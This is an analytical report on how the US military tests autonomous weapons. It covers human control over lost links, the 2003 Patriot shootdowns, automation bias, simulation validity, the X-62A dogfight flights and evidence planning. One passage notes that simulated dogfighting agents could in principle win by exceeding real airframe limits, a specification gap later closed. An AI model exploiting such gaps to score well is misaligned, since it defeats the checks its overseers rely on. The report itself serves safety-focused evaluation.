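The notional aircraft locks its weapons after 5 seconds without a link. But if an enemy starts jamming 4 seconds before release, the aircraft attacks before the lock takes effect, and nobody can stop it. The program could fix this by allowing release only if the aircraft has received a signal from the operator's station within the past second. Testers could then check the fix by cutting the link at random moments in the last 10 seconds before release.

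Other weapons keep operating after losing the link, because their users want to be able to attack through jamming. Tan cites Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025. Operators chose the final targets on their screens, but the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the radio signal. Nobody can supervise a weapon once the link is lost, so people have to control it beforehand by choosing the target, area, time and conditions.

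In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) distinguish direct control, an operator's ability to override the machine, from indirect control, the trust that people can have in the system's performance. They find both in the US directive on autonomous weapons, which relies mainly on design, testing and training but also requires a weapon in difficulty to break off or request operator input. Without a communications link to the operator, the weapon can't request input, so it has to break off. If it continues instead, the evidence for human control has to come from what people did before launch and how reliably the weapon follows its instructions.

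The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends testing whether a system that works without human intervention operates reliably within its commander's intent. A monitor can enforce the limits on area and time, but testers still need to know whether those limits match what the commander wanted. They could give 20 officers the same written orders, have them enter the limits in the planning software, and count the mistakes. They could then describe ten objects inside the area and ask the officers which ones the weapon would attack. If most officers expect it to spare a radar on a hospital roof, but it attacks that radar in simulation, the limits did not convey their judgment, even though the weapon stayed inside its area.

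Control exercised in advance also weakens with time. In Tan's scenario, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the formation scatters before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to it. At an illustrative speed of 30 kilometers per hour, a tank can travel 10 kilometers in 20 minutes, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometers. After five minutes, the circle would cover only about 20 square kilometers. An operator's choice of a formation on a screen is a much weaker decision to attack whatever vehicles the drones find 20 minutes later. A program could make the authorization expire after a few minutes and test that the drones break off the attack when it does.

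### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army air defense system whose radar and computers identify targets and manage missile launches against them. Its manufacturer, Raytheon, has described it as automated with a human override, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft despite the override.

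The Patriot system had classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation (radar-seeking) missile and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reports that three airmen died. In another incident, a Patriot battery locked its radar onto a US F-16 south of Najaf. The pilot fired first and disabled the battery with a radar-seeking missile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. No soldiers were hurt.

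US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in that phase of the war. Nine were successful engagements of ballistic missiles, and the other two were the shootdowns. A large share of the few decisions to fire were therefore wrong. That share is not the risk to a friendly aircraft, because it leaves out every aircraft that a crew correctly left alone.

The explanations differ in how much they blame the crews. An Army briefing pointed to training. The officers who controlled Patriot fire had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had atrophied, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Major General Michael Vane, who then headed the Army's air defense branch, worried about a "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation". Those concerns prompted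 a review of the incidents, which a team from the Army Research Laboratory began at his request in 2004, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*.

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, put more of the blame on the machine. According to SpaceNews, the public summary of its classified report concluded that Patriot had been given too much autonomy and that its crews should have had a greater role in choosing targets. It also cited the poor performance of systems for identifying friendly aircraft and the difficulty of combining Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors.

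John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory with long experience of Patriot, wrote *Patriot Wars* for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The report attributes the shootdowns to a mix of human and machine failures. This seems more convincing than blaming only the crew or only the machine, because the remedies depend on each other. Giving the crew a greater role helps only if they have better information than the machine or can judge the same information better. If the display repeats the machine's mistaken label and the identification system adds nothing useful, an alert operator may well approve the same shot. Better displays are also of little use if the crew has lost the habit of checking them.

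The problem persisted after the inquiries. In 2010, the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, reported that Patriot's complexity had exceeded its operators' capabilities and training.

### Too much trust, and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other information shows that it is wrong. It may lead an air defense crew to shoot down a friendly aircraft. Operators can also trust a machine too little and overrule it when it is right, which may let an enemy missile through.

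Helmer and colleagues point out that testers often don't account for mistaken overrides. They also note that a machine that is right 95% of the time, but whose errors people struggle to fix, may be less reliable in practice than one that is right 90% of the time and works better with its operators. Suppose the operators of the 95% machine correct one error in five, for a combined score of 96%. If the operators of the 90% machine correct four errors in five, their combined score is 98%. But if they also overrule the machine in 5% of the cases where it is right, they lose 4.5 percentage points and the score falls to 93.5%. Here, a program that measured only how often people catch errors would choose the less reliable system.

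A controlled experiment can separate the effect of the machine's advice from the difficulty of the task. For example, testers could ask 40 operators to classify the same 100 recorded radar tracks. They would randomly assign half of the operators to see the machine's label for each track, while the other half saw only the radar data. The machine would mislabel ten of the tracks. The results might look like this (the figures are illustrative):

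| | Operators without the label | Operators with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the 10 tracks that the machine gets wrong | 15% | 45% |
| Errors on the 90 tracks that it gets right | 15% | 4% |
| Errors on all 100 tracks | 15% | 8.1% |

The machine's label nearly halves operators' errors on average, but triples them on the tracks where the machine is wrong. The average improvement is a good reason to give operators the label. However, a safety case that relies on operators to catch the machine's mistakes has to use their 45% error rate on those tracks. If the program instead used the 15% error rate of operators working alone, it would underestimate by a factor of three how often they miss the machine's mistakes.

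The program could then try to lower the 45% and repeat the experiment. For instance, operators could record their own judgment before they see the label. This would probably slow them down, so the change also has to fit the time budget.

### Few operators, and they expect a fault

Software can fly a simulated aircraft thousands of times overnight, but trials that need people can't be repeated that often. Helmer and colleagues write that, for most systems, a test team might get tens of participants at best, and that nobody has yet shown a way around this limit.

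Suppose 20 operators each face one situation in which they should stop an attack, and all of them stop it in time. The true rate of missed interventions could still be as high as about 14% at 95% confidence, by the formula used earlier for searches without a breach. The requirement for the notional aircraft allows at most 5%, and showing that it is met at the same confidence would take 59 operators with no misses.

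Repeated trials with the same operator provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials. If 20 operators complete ten trials each without a miss, and the trials are independent, the bound on the miss rate falls to about 1.5%. But an operator who misses one reason to stop is more likely than others to miss the next, because some people are less attentive or have misunderstood the display. With a moderate correlation of 0.3 between each operator's trials, the 200 trials are equivalent to only about 54 independent ones, and the bound is about 5.4%. More trials per operator also can't reveal a type of operator missing from the sample. If one operator in ten consistently overlooks a certain warning, a group of 20 has about a 12% chance of including none of them.

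Operators also learn during the test. If 30% miss their first fault, then watch more closely and miss only 5% of the next nine, their average over ten faults is 7.5%, which might look tolerable. In service, though, faults may be months apart, and operators may be about as unprepared for each one as they were for the first fault in the test. Testers should therefore report the result for first faults separately. A test with 20 operators provides only 20 of these observations, however many trials it includes.

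Operators know that testers often cause faults on purpose, so they also tend to expect one. In the Patriot testing that DOT&E reported in 2010, the crew had advance knowledge of part of an information security test. Even without such a leak, an operator told to expect an evaluation is likely to pay closer attention than one in the sixth hour of a routine watch. The experiment with radar tracks has the same weakness, because people quickly learn to doubt a machine that is wrong on 10% of tracks. If it were wrong on one track in 1,000, they would probably trust it more and miss a larger share of its errors.

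Ideally, faults would be as rare in the test as they are in service, but such a test would take a lot of operators' time. If testers put a fault into one four-hour watch in 20, they need 400 watches, or 1,600 hours of operators' time, to observe 20 faults. A compromise that takes less time is to run long sessions of routine work, place the fault at an unpredictable time, and leave some sessions without any fault. Testers could also keep operators who have finished away from those who haven't started. They should choose typical operators from several units, because a contractor's most experienced crew may notice problems that a newly trained one would not.

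A small test with operators can show that a design doesn't work, but it can't show that operators will almost never miss a reason to stop. If six of 20 operators fail to stop an attack when they should, the program has good evidence of a serious problem and doesn't need to test another 40 to confirm it. Small tests are therefore most useful early, when engineers can still change the display, the procedure or the number of aircraft that each person supervises. Helmer and colleagues complain that testing with operators traditionally comes late in development, when changes are difficult.

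### The dispute over "appropriate"

Klare (2023) observes in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment* that neither the original directive nor its revision defines "appropriate levels of human judgment". Supporters of the wording consider this a strength, while critics think that nobody can verify an undefined standard.

According to Tan, the US mission to the United Nations said in a 2016 statement that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the environment in which a weapon operates. A ship's defenses may have seconds to respond to a missile over open sea, while an aircraft hunting radars near a town may have minutes and many more civilians to consider. A rule suited to the aircraft could therefore leave the ship unable to defend itself in time.

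According to Firlej and Taeihagh, US officials also avoid the word "control" because they consider it misleading and too restrictive. A US delegation to UN talks on autonomous weapons argued that someone who reflexively presses a button to approve a machine's recommendations controls every strike but exercises little judgment. This is a good argument against a rule that merely requires a person to approve each attack. But it also undermines the flexible standard, because an inspector can't tell from a weapon's design whether its operators will think or just press the button, and the program can find out only by testing them.

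Klare doubts that the directive's review process is much of an obstacle. He thinks designers can expect approval as long as they methodically check off its requirements. An undefined requirement is especially easy to check off, because a program can describe whatever its operators do as "appropriate".

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to give the phrase more content in its draft of the annual defense bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), systems would have to:

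- allow human operators to supervise them;
- include ways to intervene or end an action, and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control;
- give controllers adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection;
- comply with international law, the rules of engagement and department policy.

The draft may change, and it may not become law. It would help testers, because they can inspect most of these features, and the records would help investigators learn why an operator failed to intervene. But the missile in the time budget could have every listed feature and still give its operator 12 seconds for a task that takes 17. "Adequate" monitoring data raises the same question as "appropriate" judgment. It also isn't clear how a weapon that keeps attacking after it loses its link could meet the requirement for supervision.

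Congress probably can't write one set of figures for every weapon, so the policy has to stay somewhat flexible. Each program can still commit to figures for its own weapon, as in the notional aircraft's requirement for operator intervention, and testers can check results against them. Before anyone sees the test results, the officials who approve the weapon should judge whether those figures are appropriate for the mission. If the program chooses its figures afterward, it can set them at whatever level its operators reached.

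The committee's draft would also make the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for ensuring that these weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Tests with operators take a lot of staff time, so the cut would probably leave more programs to judge their own evidence of human control.

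## Using evidence from simulation, stand-in platforms and earlier versions

The most direct evidence about the notional aircraft comes from flying the finished aircraft, with its final software and typical operators, against a realistic enemy, but no program can gather enough of this evidence. The finished aircraft exists only near the end of development, when faults cost most to fix. Some tests are too dangerous to fly, such as flying two aircraft at each other to see whether they avoid a collision. Foreign observers may also learn what the aircraft can do by watching flights on an open range. Livermore and Leonard therefore expect testers of autonomy to run most test points in simulation and to fly only the most important ones.

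The program fills the gap in its evidence with results from simulators, other vehicles and earlier versions of the software. None of these is the system a commander will use, so the program has to argue that each one matches that system in every respect that affects the result. Results from a simulated turn apply to the real aircraft if the simulation has the right speed, bank and delay. The color of the simulated ground does not affect the turn, but it may greatly affect whether the aircraft recognizes a radar, so a simulator that provides good evidence about turns can be worthless for testing recognition.

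### Accrediting a simulation for one use

The Department of Defense's formal process for making this argument about simulations is called verification, validation and accreditation. In verification, engineers check that the simulation correctly implements the model they designed, for instance that the turn radius grows with the square of the speed. In validation, they check that the model matches the real system closely enough for the intended use, mainly by comparing it with measurements. In accreditation, an official decides that the simulation is acceptable for a stated purpose. The department's Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), requires all three for simulations that complement live data in an operational evaluation.

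An accreditation might cover using the simulator to estimate how close the notional aircraft comes to a straight boundary in winds up to 15 meters per second. It would not cover corners, false satellite signals or the recognition of school buses. A team that wants to use the simulator for one of these needs a new accreditation, even if the simulator's code is unchanged.

The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems advises engineers to compare the spread of simulated and live results as well as the average. Suppose that in simulation the aircraft's closest approach to the boundary during a search averages 60 meters, with a standard deviation of 10 meters. In flight the average is also 60 meters, but the standard deviation is 30. If both follow a normal distribution, the simulated aircraft crosses the boundary about once in a billion searches, while the real one crosses it in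 about 2.3% of them and fails its 1% requirement. An engineer who compared only the averages would see no difference. Ten flights would almost always be enough to reveal a difference in spread this large.

A few live tests can refute a simulation much more easily than they can confirm it. If the simulation predicts a breach in one search flight in 10,000, the chance of seeing any breach in 20 flights is about 0.2%, so a single breach is strong evidence that the simulation is wrong. Twenty flights without a breach would show with 95% confidence only that the breach rate is below about 14%. Testers should therefore fly the conditions in which the simulation is most likely to be wrong, and record its predictions before they fly. If engineers then adjust the simulation to fit the results, those flights can no longer validate it, and the program needs new ones.

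The guidebook also recommends running the aircraft's actual software inside the simulation, and using government-owned simulators so that the developer doesn't evaluate its own work. Running the actual software can be slow because some autonomy software works properly only in real time. At that speed, 100,000 half-hour searches would take one computer almost six years, or 100 computers about three weeks.

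### When the simulation leaves out the cause

The guidebook calls it a "reality gap" when a simulated environment fails to account for real-world uncertainties and interactions. Suppose the notional aircraft's onboard computer slows down when hot, and on a hot day with many radars in view, the aircraft takes 3 seconds to respond at the boundary instead of half a second. The simulation runs the same software on a cool desktop computer and assumes half a second throughout.

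In the simulation, the aircraft switches to its backup at the 310-meter margin, which allows 25 meters for the delay, and ends up 30 meters inside the line. On a hot day, the real aircraft flies 150 meters before it starts to turn and crosses the line by 95 meters. The program could run 100,000 simulated searches, or a million more, without finding this fault, because none of them includes the heat. Test flights on cool mornings would also miss it. Engineers could catch it with a cheap bench test by running the software on the real computer in a heated chamber and timing its responses.

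Although engineers can't list everything a simulation omits, they can identify what it holds constant. Here that would include the response time, and somebody would have to justify setting it at half a second.

The Air Combat Evolution program of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, came close to this problem. It trained software agents to dogfight in simulated F-16s, where they consistently beat human pilots. But according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe, so an agent could in principle have won with a turn that would have broken a real aircraft. The team added the rules before live flights began, so no aircraft came to harm. It could do this because engineers already knew that airframes have structural limits, but an omission that nobody recognizes is much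 harder to correct.

### Mixing live and simulated parts

Testers can avoid some of these omissions by putting real equipment into a partly simulated situation, which is usually called live, virtual and constructive testing. Live parts are real people using real equipment, virtual parts are simulated vehicles controlled by real people, and constructive parts are simulated vehicles controlled by a computer.

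Livermore and Leonard give the example of a collision-avoidance test in which a real aircraft flies toward a simulated one. The test system feeds the simulated aircraft's position to the real aircraft's software, which reacts as it would to a real aircraft, but nobody can die in a collision. Testers can also add more aircraft, degrade the sensor data or remove satellite navigation without arranging these conditions in flight.

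The results apply to whatever is real in the test: the decision software, the onboard computer, the flight controls, the wind and the aircraft's own weight. They don't apply to detection, because the test system gives the software the other aircraft's position. Livermore and Leonard suggest testing the sensors separately. Suppose the software avoids the simulated aircraft in 99.5% of encounters, and a separate test shows that the camera detects a real one early enough in 90%. The complete system then avoids a collision in about 89.6% of encounters, assuming that a missed or late detection always leads to a collision.

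Even that figure may be too high. A real camera may detect the other aircraft, lose it against a cloud and find it again two seconds later in a slightly different place. Software that has only received smooth, complete data may handle this badly, and neither of the separate tests would show it. The program needs at least some tests in which the real sensor feeds the real software, perhaps with the two aircraft far enough apart in altitude that they can't collide.

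### Stand-in vehicles

A stand-in, or surrogate, platform is a different vehicle that runs the same autonomy software. The Department of Defense guidebook describes a possible progression from simulated physics to small uncrewed aircraft, then a modified fighter, and finally the operational platform. Small aircraft are cheap, easy to schedule and less dangerous when they crash.

The software's logic carries over best: whether it searches in a sensible order, obeys a changed boundary, and responds to a lost link as its designers intended. Distances and timings usually don't carry over. Suppose a small stand-in flies at 20 meters per second and banks at 45 degrees, with the same half-second delay and 30-meter position error as the notional aircraft. Its turn radius is about 41 meters, so it needs a boundary margin of about 81 meters. If the notional aircraft used that margin, it would cross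 the boundary by about 200 meters. The formula for the margin carries over, so the acquisition program can check it with the stand-in and then apply it using measurements from the real aircraft.

The difference may be too large for any formula to correct for. Search (2025) argues in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* that conclusions about high-performance aircraft drawn from drone simulations are likely to be invalid, because drones differ so much in speed and maneuverability. Search is an Air Force test pilot and the paper introduces his own training environment, so he has some reason to stress the weaknesses of the alternatives, but physics supports his conclusion.

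Connecting the software to a new vehicle can also introduce faults. Livermore and Leonard warn that software that complies with a common interface standard may still not work on a particular aircraft, because each aircraft needs its own layer of code to translate between the standard and its controls. Tests on a stand-in therefore don't check the product's layer. They conclude that tests on smaller aircraft can greatly reduce the testing needed on the full-scale one, but can't replace it.

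### Data that the developers never see

A program can test a learned component, such as the aircraft's radar recognizer, on recorded data without flying anything. The result is useful only if the recordings differ from those the developers used. The Department of Defense manual therefore separates four kinds of dataset.

| Dataset | Purpose | Do the developers have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers use it to teach the model. Nobody may use it to evaluate operational performance | Yes |
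| Validation | Developers use it to check how well the model is learning and to adjust the settings that control the learning | Yes |
| Test | Developers and testers use it to assess the finished model in a consistent way | Yes |
| Independent test | Testers use it to assess how the model copes with operational conditions, including unfamiliar and erroneous inputs | No |

(Validation here means something narrower than the validation of a whole system or simulation.)

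Developers can overfit to a test set without cheating. Suppose they build 20 versions of the recognizer, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and score them all on the same 200 test pictures. Chance alone will typically move a score by about 2 percentage points either way. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will score about 94%, and the developers will naturally deliver that one. On an independent set of pictures, which played no part in the choice, that version would score about 90%.

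The manual makes the operational testers and a "trusted agent" appointed by the program manager responsible for withholding the independent set. It also forbids any instance in the independent set from appearing in the other three sets. This rule still allows near-duplicates, because two video frames taken a tenth of a second apart are different instances but almost the same picture. A careful test team would separate the data by site or by flight, so that no radar in the independent set also appears in the training data.

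The set also loses its independence with use. If the developers revise the model each time the testers report a score, and this happens 20 times, the program is again choosing the best of 20 versions on the same pictures. The manual suggests that the independent set could grow over time, which would help if the testers scored each new version mostly on the new material.

### The X-62A flights

The X-62A, also called VISTA, is the best-known public case of learned software moving from simulation to a real aircraft. It is a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft, and it served as a stand-in for future uncrewed fighters. Its agents trained in billions of simulated engagements using reinforcement learning, a method that Manual 5000.101 excludes.

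The first flights took place in December 2022. In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the program manager reports that agents from four developers flew against simulated adversaries with simulated weapons. The team found some differences from the simulation results but no major problems. It also skipped a planned phase with smaller aircraft, which he says saved a year or more.

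In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot. The team began with defensive maneuvers and worked up to nose-to-nose engagements in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports a total of 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* gives the same number of flights for December 2022 to September 2023, but Air & Space Forces Magazine reports 21 flights before the dogfights began.

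Safety pilots aboard the aircraft could disconnect the agent at any time, but according to Kohler they never had to during the dogfights. The aircraft also has a safety trip system, which an official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said lets the team update agents from flight data and fly them again within hours without airworthiness or safety issues. Runtime assurance offers the same advantage, because the safety evidence rests on a part that stays fixed while the agents change.

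The flights showed that, with these protections, learned software can control a full-size fighter through violent maneuvers near another aircraft. They also showed that a team can change such software very quickly and keep flying. Neither result was obvious beforehand.

These flights provide little evidence of how often an agent would fail. Even if one unchanging system had flown 21 times without an intervention, that would show, at 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 13% of flights need one. But the software changed by an average of almost 5,000 lines per flight, and several developers supplied agents, so the flights were not repeated trials of one system. The public also doesn't know who won the dogfights, because the results are classified.

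The largest gap concerns sensors. As Search explains, the agents received their opponent's position and movements directly as data, so they did not have to find it. The data came to fewer than 100 numbers, while a real sensor suite might produce megabits every second for the aircraft to interpret. The tests also did not include jamming or an opponent that withheld its data. In this respect the dogfights were mixed tests of the kind Livermore and Leonard describe, even though both aircraft were real. They provide evidence about how the agents maneuver once they know where the enemy is.

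Have Remy, a later project on the same aircraft, tested the step from simulation to flight more directly. Aerospace America reports that at least five agents flew about half a dozen times in the fall of 2025, evading simulated missiles. Engineers had trained them in simplified simulations with randomly varied conditions, hoping that the range would cover the real aircraft. The agents mostly flew as expected, but to turn left, one of them banked right and pushed the nose down, leaving the crew floating in their seats.

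The participants agreed that the method worked, but they have published no measurements that would let outsiders check this. Random variation also covers only the conditions that someone thought to vary. If the engineers of the notional aircraft varied its weight and the wind but not its response time, their agents would still encounter the overheated computer for the first time in flight.

### What a change does to earlier results

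A program must argue that results from one version of a system apply to the next, as it must for results from a stand-in platform. Updating the software, retraining a component or fitting a new sensor can invalidate that argument. Even moving a trained recognizer to a smaller computer can change what it recognizes, because engineers often compress the model to make it fit. Under the Department of Defense manual, evaluators are to consider the effects of such compression.

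Evidence can also go out of date even if nobody modifies the system. The enemy may adopt a new tactic, or the armed force may use the system for a new mission. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of a surveillance aircraft that was built to rely on GPS in a low-intensity conflict but is then needed in a war where the enemy blocks GPS. The guidebook also warns that a system that learns in service may gradually lose its training for rare but important situations, because it spends most of its time in common ones.

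Directive 3000.09 requires further verification, validation and testing whenever a program changes an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon after its initial operational test. The purpose is to make sure the change has not weakened critical safety features. The program must run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that what used to work still does, and automate them where feasible.

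The regression tests must also identify new operating states and changes to the state transition matrix, a table of the system's states and the events that move it from one to another. New or revised states need more testing, and changes to the matrix may require another operational test of the whole system. For example, an update might make the notional aircraft circle for a minute after it loses its link, instead of heading home immediately. Circling is a new state, and testers would have to check that the weapons stay locked when the aircraft enters it during an attack.

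This part of the rule suits hand-written software better than learned components. Retraining the recognizer changes which objects the aircraft takes for radars, but the aircraft keeps the same states and still moves from searching to attacking when it recognizes a radar. The matrix looks identical, so the program has to rely on the more general duty to test any change. A new enemy tactic doesn't change the weapon, but the directive lists expected countermeasures among the changes that can send a weapon back to senior review.

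Regression results for learned components need a case-by-case comparison, because the overall error rate can fall even when the component gets worse in some conditions. Suppose the old recognizer gets 50 of 1,000 pictures wrong and the retrained one gets 30 wrong. If the old version got 15 of those 30 right, and all 15 show snow, the update has made the aircraft worse in winter.

### Which results survive an update

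Few programs could repeat every test after every update, although that would be the safest policy. Testing the limits requirement alone takes 150 flying hours, so a team that updates its software every month would do little else. To decide which tests to repeat, the program can record which parts of the system and which conditions each result depended on. When one of these changes, testers mark every result that depended on it. The table applies this method to the notional aircraft.

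| Change | Results that probably still hold | Results to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers retrain the radar recognizer | Turning back at the boundary, locking the weapons after a lost link | Recognition of radars and protected objects, and tests of how well operators catch its mistakes |
| Technicians fit a heavier camera | The delay on the operator's link, officers' use of the planning software | Recognition, turn radius, fuel reserve and the load on the onboard computer |
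| The enemy starts to shift false satellite signals slowly | Turn radius, operators' reaction times | Every boundary result that relied on satellite positions |

The first row assumes that the recognizer can't interfere with the boundary monitor. The guidebook recommends code isolation, which keeps safety-critical software separate from the rest so that changes to noncritical parts need only limited tests. This costs more at the start and needs a modular design. Isolation can prevent the recognizer from overwriting the monitor's memory, but it can't prevent the recognizer from sending another component a correctly formatted message with wrong content.

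When an old result may only partly apply to an updated version, the program has to decide how much to count it. Suppose the old version completed 299 searches without a breach, and the updated one then completes 50, also without a breach. At 95% confidence, the breach rate is below about 5.8% if only the 50 count, or below about 0.9% if all 349 do. The program can reasonably combine them if the monitor prevents the breaches and nobody has changed it. If the aircraft stayed in bounds mainly because its search software turned it in time, and engineers have just rewritten that software, only the 50 should count.

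A compromise is to count each old search as, say, half a new one, which gives a limit of about 1.5%. The figure of one half is a judgment about how similar the two versions are, and no experiment can determine it. The reviewers should agree on it before the new flights, when nobody yet knows which figure would let the aircraft pass.

The list of dependencies may be wrong, so testers should repeat a few of the tests whose results they expect to still hold. If the retrained recognizer changes the distance at which the aircraft turns back, perhaps because it uses more computing time, the engineers have misunderstood how the parts affect each other and should distrust the other results they planned to keep.

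### Monitoring after fielding

Some failures will appear only in service. The Department of Defense guidebook says that complete testing before fielding is often impossible, and that many of the most serious failures are very rare. It recommends continuous monitoring of fielded systems, regular tests in realistic scenarios, and teams that try to make the system fail. Directive 3000.09 includes monitoring in service among the points officials check before they approve fielding.

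The Department of Defense manual requires programs to set the criteria that will trigger new tests after fielding, and to plan how to detect changes in the design or environment that might call for them. Test organizations have to support ways to detect data drift, which occurs when the inputs in service come to differ from those in training and testing. For example, if 2% of the test searches took place over snow and the share in service rises to 40%, an automatic check can raise an alarm before anyone knows whether the aircraft has made a mistake. The check would probably not detect a good decoy, because decoys are designed to look like ordinary targets.

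A fleet in service produces data quickly. If 100 aircraft each fly four searches a week, they complete 400 searches a week, which is more than the whole test for the limits requirement. But the data are poorer than test data. Without range equipment, nobody can check the positions in the aircraft's log. Aircraft that crash or are shot down may return no log, and a fault may have caused some of those losses. The logs that do come back may therefore understate the failure rate.

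When monitoring reveals a problem, the manual calls for the ability to disengage the system, switch it to a safer mode or go back to an earlier version. Going back is attractive because the earlier version has already passed its tests, but those tests reflected the sensors and enemy of that time. Someone should therefore check what else has changed before a unit reloads the older software.

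## Planning the evidence before a decision

A program can't collect most of its evidence in the last few months before a fielding review. To test the notional aircraft, it needs a range that allows jamming, aircraft fitted with recorders, and dozens of operators from ordinary units. Each takes months or years to arrange, so the program has to start long before it knows whether the aircraft works. If it waits until the aircraft is ready to fly, it may reach the review without enough evidence to show that the aircraft is sound, even if it is.

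### Working back from the fielding review

Planners start with the claim officials will have to accept, then work out what evidence would support it, which test would produce that evidence, and what the test requires. One claim for the notional aircraft is that at most 1% of its searches contain a breach, whether satellite navigation is working or jammed. The limit applies separately to each condition, so the program needs two sets of searches, one with navigation working and one with it jammed.

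The shortest plan requires 299 searches without a breach in each condition, or 598 in total. If two test aircraft each complete nine searches a week after allowing for bad weather, the flights take 34 weeks. But an aircraft with a true breach rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the permitted rate, still has a 45% chance of failing, because a single breach in the 598 searches is enough to fail it. A longer plan requires 473 searches in each condition and allows one breach per condition. This cuts the chance of failing to 16%, but the flights take 53 weeks.

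The program has to choose between these plans before the flights begin. Suppose it chooses the short plan, sees one breach under jamming, and only then extends the jamming set to 473 searches. An aircraft exactly at the 1% limit would pass the test about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because the extension gives it a second chance to pass. A test can include an extension only if the planners allowed for it when they calculated the numbers.

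Suppose the program chooses the longer plan. Reviewers need the test report two months before the review, and analysts need two months to write it. The flights therefore have to end four months before the review and start about 17 months before it. The table shows when earlier steps would have to happen, based on illustrative lead times.

| What testers need | When they need it | Time to get it | Latest date to order it |
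|---|---|---|---|
| Two test aircraft with recorders | 17 months before the review | 18 months | 35 months before |
| Range time, with permission to jam satellite signals | 17 months before | 12 months | 29 months before |
| Tracking equipment, installed and calibrated | 17 months before | 12 months | 29 months before |
| Analysts who can read the aircraft's internal logs | 17 months before | 9 months | 26 months before |
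| At least 59 typical operators from several units | 10 months before | 6 months | 16 months before |

The program has to order the test aircraft almost three years before the review, when the design may still change. If it waited six months for a more settled design, it would have to either delay the review by six months or give up about 470 of the 946 searches.

### The test master plan and the decision support key

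Programs record this planning in a test and evaluation master plan. The Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024) describes it as an agreement between the program manager and the test organizations on what to test and why. A working team writes it alongside the acquisition strategy, early enough to inform requests for proposals, contracts and the first program decision. The team updates it for later decisions and after major changes in funding or capability. (The department is changing its acquisition rules, so a program should check for a newer edition.)

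The plan has to include an integrated decision support key. For each decision, the key lists the criteria the system must meet before the program goes ahead, and the live data and simulation results testers need to judge whether it meets them. The key combines two frameworks that developmental and operational testers used to keep separately. The team fills it in by starting from each decision and working backward to the tests, so every test must inform a decision.

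Several decisions about the notional aircraft would require evidence that it stays inside the area. Before formal development there is no aircraft to fly, so the evidence might be a proof of the switching rule and a simulation based on turns measured on a similar aircraft. Before production, the program might require 300 forced approaches to the boundary without a crossing. Before fielding, it would need the 946 searches.

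If the key lists no data for a decision, the program has found a demonstration risk while it is still cheap to fix. The key can also show that a test's results will arrive a month after the decision. But an entry that says only "flight test" could mean ten flights or 946, so the team should record the number of trials and the conditions.

The plan should also cover conditions at the edge of expected use. According to the Defense Acquisition University's guide *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, testing should stress a system to at least the limits of its planned missions, and for some systems beyond normal operating limits. The notional aircraft's requirement covers wind up to 15 meters per second. A few flights at 18 meters per second would not count toward its breach rate, but they would show whether it drifts 20 meters or 2 kilometers over the line in stronger wind.

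CNAS (2025) recommends that program offices keep revising their metrics with testers and operators, because technical metrics may not reflect how well a system performs in a mission. This is sensible early on, when nobody knows which metrics matter. But the plan should set the final metrics before the scored flights begin, so that the program can't choose ones the aircraft happens to pass.

### What the contract has to provide

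Testers also need access to the system's internals, which a contractor may not have to provide unless the contract requires it. Access to the internal logs is the most urgent, because designers have to include the connections for recording them before anyone builds the test aircraft.

The contract should give testers each version of the trained recognizer in a form they can run on government computers. Testers don't need the source code to score the recognizer on pictures the developers have never seen. If testers have to send those pictures to the contractor for scoring, the developers can see them.

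Testers need the training data to check that none of it reappears in the independent test set. They can also use it to decide where to fly. If only 40 of 50,000 training pictures show snow, testers have good reason to spend some of the flying hours at a winter range.

The contract should specify what the aircraft logs, how often and in what format. It should also require the aircraft's clock to match the test range's. At 50 meters per second, a one-second difference between the clocks shifts the aircraft's apparent position by 50 meters, the position error at which it has to lock its weapons.

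Testers need documented software interfaces so they can cut the link, feed in false positions or attach their own recorder without help from the contractor's engineers. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends open, government-owned interfaces with built-in connections for recording internal decisions. Testers can then use the same equipment on competing aircraft. The guidebook also warns that an open design may help an adversary understand how the system works.

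The contractor should also have to report every software change to the program. If it retrains the recognizer without notice after 29 weeks of flying, the program may have to discard results from as many as 522 searches.

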